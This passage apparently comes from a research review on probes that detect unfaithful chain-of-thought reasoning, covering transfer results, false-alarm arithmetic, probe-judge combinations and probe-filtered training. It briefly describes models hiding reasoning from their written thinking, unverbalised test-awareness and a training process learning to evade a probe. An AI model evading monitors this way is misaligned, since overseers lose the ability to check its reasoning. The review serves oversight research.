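Probes trained on instructed rationalisation did not detectably transfer to either annotated group, although they scored 0.739 for Llama and 0.809 for Qwen on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. A high score on constructed data therefore does not guarantee that a probe will detect what annotators call unfaithful. In Llama, probes trained on one construction scored between 0.61 and 0.63 on the other, so the two constructions do have something in common.

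Only Llama's hint probe on wrong answers gave a significant result. The researchers chose this test and its Qwen counterpart in advance, and the result remained significant after they corrected for running two tests (p = 0.034). On the same task, a probe given only the question scored 0.413 and a text classifier scored 0.476, so neither difficulty nor wording is likely to explain the transfer.

Other checks make the result less certain. When the researchers kept only the 47 hint cases that the model had failed on two further attempts, the score was 0.596 (p = 0.078). Without the reduction to 50 dimensions, it was 0.56 to 0.57. When they trained the probes on hint data from LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Llama's probe no longer transferred. Qwen's did, unlike before, with a score of 0.553 (p = 0.046, uncorrected). This suggests that Qwen's wrong answers contain a signal, which the earlier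 probe may have missed because it had too little data.

A probe trained on right answers surprisingly also detects unfaithfulness behind wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: in both cases, the written steps did not produce the answer the model would have reached by itself. This is an interpretation of the annotated cases, and what the probe detects remains unknown. It isn't the most obvious difference between the classes, because the difference of means in the hint data doesn't align with that in the annotated data (cosine −0.11). The probe's weights can still transfer because fitting also accounts for correlations between entries, so directions with little variance can matter.

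Even this successful transfer would be of little use to an overseer. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.616 would detect 19% of unfaithful cases at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 10% for flagging chains of thought at random.

The failure of instructed examples fits earlier work on off-policy training data, text that the monitored model did not produce naturally. Angdembay and colleagues report that *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2025) found that such data make probes less accurate, and predicted that current deception probes may fail on a model's natural output.

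### Other hints, positions and tasks

Probes have transferred better between kinds of hint. *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal* trained a probe on each of six kinds of hint and tested it on the others, using OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' average AUROC was 0.845 on the kind of hint they were trained on and 0.745 on other kinds. They transferred best among four kinds that state the suggested answer in words, such as a professor's opinion or a tag in the prompt, where AUROCs were generally between 0.8 and 0.9.

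The results differed for the two remaining kinds of hint. One moves the suggested option to position A. Probes trained on it scored between 0.28 and 0.65 on other hints, so some ranked the cases in the wrong order. The other claims to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. A probe trained on it scored 0.873 on the professor's opinion, but a probe trained on the professor's opinion scored only 0.684 on it. The author suggests that the probes detect persuasion by an authority rather than influence in general, so they could miss hints that work in other ways.

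Question difficulty could explain part of this transfer, since a probe that detects hard questions could work across different hints.

The probes did not transfer between positions. At layer 36, a probe trained at the end of the prompt scored 0.749 there but 0.563 at the end of the reasoning. A probe trained at the end of the reasoning scored 0.938 there and 0.557 at the end of the prompt. An overseer who wants predictions at both points therefore needs a separate probe for each.

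Bhan and colleagues tested transfer between tasks, for explanations that models wrote after answering. They took a direction fitted on one task and used it to detect unfaithful explanations in another. The tasks were two-step questions, news classification and legal classification, and the table gives F1 scores:

| Trained on → tested on | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
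| Two-step questions → news | 52.2% | 47.2% | 61.3% |
| Two-step questions → legal texts | 56.1% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| News → legal texts | 45.3% | 42.2% | 63.1% |

Bhan and colleagues conclude that transfer works for two of the three pairs on the largest model, but not on the smaller models. The similarity of the directions in the largest model is consistent with this. The news and legal directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.49, while the directions for two-step questions and legal texts were partly opposed (−0.37).

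The F1 scores are less convincing because none reaches the 66.7% that labelling every explanation positive would give on balanced data. A fixed threshold will also misclassify many cases if the probe's scores all shift upwards on a new task, even when the probe still ranks those cases well. Reporting AUROCs would show whether the probe's direction had failed or only its threshold.

### How many flagged cases are unfaithful

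A probe that carries over to new cases may still raise mostly false alarms, because unfaithful reasoning may be much rarer in practice than in the training data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains of thought are unfaithful, and a probe flags 80% of the unfaithful chains and 20% of the faithful ones. It flags 40 unfaithful chains and 190 faithful ones, so only 40 of the 230 flagged chains, or about 17%, are unfaithful.

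In general, if a share π of cases is unfaithful, the detection rate is t and the false alarm rate is f, then the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

| Share of all cases that are unfaithful | Share of flagged cases that are unfaithful |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 4% |

These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 if scores are normally distributed with equal spread, which is better than any of the probes that transferred to annotated cases. The probe would still help an overseer who has time to check only some of the reasoning. Checking the 230 chains it flags would find 40 unfaithful ones, compared with about 12 in 230 chains chosen at random.

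With a higher threshold, the probe's flags are more reliable, but it misses more unfaithful cases. Under the same normal distributions, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of faithful cases would detect about 26% of unfaithful ones, and about 58% of the flagged cases would be unfaithful.

A probe's probabilities also need correcting when the share of unfaithful cases differs from that in its training data. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful cases gives a chain of thought an 80% probability of being unfaithful, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 5% of the new cases are unfaithful, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

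Nobody knows how common unfaithful reasoning is in ordinary use. About 26% of the labelled chains in FaithCoT-Bench are unfaithful. Young's figures for unacknowledged hints count only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, so they can't be used as a base rate for prompts without planted hints.

In the hint experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the probe flagged 88% of answers changed by an unacknowledged hint and 37% of unaffected answers. If 5% of answers were changed by such a hint and the rest were unaffected, about 11% of the probe's flags would be correct. For the text judges, the figure would be about 7% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 3% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 5% for picking answers at random. The probe used the default threshold of 0.5, so choosing a threshold to suit the expected share of changed answers would probably improve its result.

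### Adding a text judge

A probe and a judge that reads the text can complement each other if they make different mistakes. On Llama's 144 annotated wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.656 and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had 0.599. Their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), and averaging them after putting both on the same scale gave an AUROC of 0.699.

Averaging two independent signals of this strength should give about 0.68, so the gain is about what one would expect from a low correlation. The 95% interval for the improvement over the judge runs from 0.02 to 0.19. The improvement over the probe is only 0.043, and the researchers give no interval for it. A combination that learned how much weight to give each score reached only 0.666. The probe also helped little where the judge was least certain. It scored 0.536 on the middle third of the judge's ratings, though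 that group has only 48 cases.

If 5% of cases are unfaithful and the false alarm rate is 20%, using the combination instead of the judge alone would raise the share of flags that are correct from about 8% to 11%. Combining two stronger detectors would help more. If each detected 80% of unfaithful cases with a 20% false alarm rate, and their errors were independent, flagging only the cases that both flagged would detect 64% of unfaithful cases with a 4% false alarm rate. About 46% of the flagged cases would then be unfaithful.

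Using a probe and a judge together may also take less computation than using a judge alone. A judge is another model that has to read every chain of thought, while a probe adds very little computation when the activations are already available. An overseer could run the probe on everything and send only the flagged cases to the judge. However, a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, might detect more of what the probe detects, which would make the combination less useful.

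### Training a model against a probe

Instead of checking finished reasoning, developers can use a probe to change how a model reasons. Parekh and Goyal did this in May 2026 with a method they call ProFIL, for probe-filtered reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes eight responses to each problem, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. ProFIL adds a filter. If p̄ is the probe's average score for a response, r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and τ is a threshold, then

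filtered reward = r if p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

Training then ignores any response with p̄ at or above τ, except that its zero reward still counts in the group's average. Suppose four of eight responses are right and the probe flags one of those four. Training makes the other three right responses more likely and the unflagged wrong ones less likely, but does not directly change the likelihood of the flagged one. A wrong response that the probe flags also escapes the penalty it would otherwise receive.

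The probe selected against "theater", the steps a model writes after it could already give the right answer. The amount of theater doesn't measure whether a hint influenced the answer or whether the earlier steps produced that answer. It also depends on correctness, because a chain of thought that never reaches the right answer counts as having no theater.

The table compares ordinary training with ProFIL on two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with seven and eight billion parameters. For the last column, a language model without access to the probe's scores compared pairs of responses in random order and chose the one with more padding relative to its length.

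| Tasks (number tested) | Flagged, ordinary training | Flagged, ProFIL | Judge found ordinary response more padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (500) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 71% |
| Programming (131) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 57% |
| Tool use (68) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 72% |
| General knowledge (500) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 58% |

For tool use, the percentages are the average share of flagged planning blocks in a response. Parekh and Goyal summarise these results as reductions of 11% to 100%, but the 100% reduction is a drop from three flagged responses to none, and the 50% reduction on general knowledge is a drop from eight to four. With a lower cutoff for flagging, the general knowledge rate was 1.8% under both kinds of training.

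The programming result is the most substantial. Another judge, GPT-4.1, rated 100 programming responses from each model against a written description of faithfulness, and the share it called faithful rose from 49% to 73%. When the models always chose the most probable token, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 18.3%, a difference of about four problems, which is too few to explain 25 fewer flagged responses. But both judges only read the text, so they can confirm that the responses contain less padding but not that the remaining steps produced the answers.

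Some of what the filter removed is easy to see without a probe. Of the 43 programming responses with high theater scores, 31 restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation". After ProFIL, none of the 131 responses did this.

A probe used in training needs fresh validation because training favours any change that lowers the probe's score. Suppose that 30 of 100 responses contain theater and the probe flags 27 of them. If training reduces the kind the probe flags from 27 to 2 but increases the kind it misses from 3 to 15, the flagged share falls from 27% to 2%, which makes the problem look nearly solved. But the true share falls only from 30% to 17%, and the probe now detects 2 of 17 cases instead of 27 of 30.

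ProFIL applies the probe to the activations of a separate, frozen copy of the original model as it processes each response. This prevents the model in training from lowering its score by changing its own activations, though it can still do so by writing different text. But the activations no longer come from the model that did the reasoning, which removes much of the reason for using a probe. If the trained model reasons in a way that leaves no sign in its text, the probe can't detect it.

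Parekh and Goyal checked the probe by repeating the forced-answer test on new programming responses. It separated the two classes with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training. The probe had scored 0.928 on held-out data before training, so the perfect figure may come from an easier comparison, such as whole responses instead of individual steps. They also trained a new probe on the updated model and found a similar fall, from 0.290 to 0.069. These checks make evasion a less likely explanation, but Parekh and Goyal trained each model only once, so the results could partly reflect differences between training runs.

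Validation could also include a test not used in training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* trained models for faithfulness by other means, then tested them on maths problems with wrong hints they had not encountered in training. It measured how often they followed the hints and how often they acknowledged doing so. A similar test after ProFIL would show whether removing late padding also makes reasoning more faithful by these measures.

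### Which models researchers have probed

Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models:

| What the probe predicts | Models |
|---|---|
| Whether a hint changed the answer | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B (Mirtaheri and Belkin); OLMo-3-7B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
| Whether annotators called the reasoning unfaithful | Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (Angdembay and colleagues) |
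| Whether the model was told which answer to justify | Seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Angdembay and colleagues) |
| Whether an explanation given after the answer is unfaithful | Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (Bhan and colleagues) |
| The final answer, before or during the reasoning | Models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B (Cox and colleagues); DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B (Boppana and colleagues) |

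The largest models appear only in the last row, where the probes predict answers rather than faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models which answer to justify. The probes did worst on the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, with AUROCs of 0.675 and 0.627, compared with 0.702 to 0.786 for the other five. The lowest score comes from only 81 examples, but the weak results matter because overseers are most likely to depend on the chains of thought of reasoning models. The researchers also ran every model in a compressed form to fit on two consumer graphics cards.

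Developers can examine the activations of their own closed models, and some describe this work in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of model internals as one check on how reliable its alignment assessment is. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written thinking contains, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

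For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features from sparse autoencoders to search training transcripts for signs of deception, awareness of being tested and other themes. According to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of that model's card, the company flagged transcripts with feature activations in the top 1%, then grouped and filtered them. Such a cutoff sets the number of cases to check regardless of how many are real.

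The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes another method, which translates activations into text. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, the model refused. Its reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the translated activations indicated suspicion of one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses this kind of unwritten reasoning. But these methods search for particular themes and don't score whether a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer.

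Outside researchers can't repeat developers' probe analyses of closed models, because fitting a probe requires activations and the developers don't release the weights needed to compute them. They can review what developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was but did not evaluate the models. Outside researchers can fit their own probes only to open-weight models, and results have differed even between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are similar in size.
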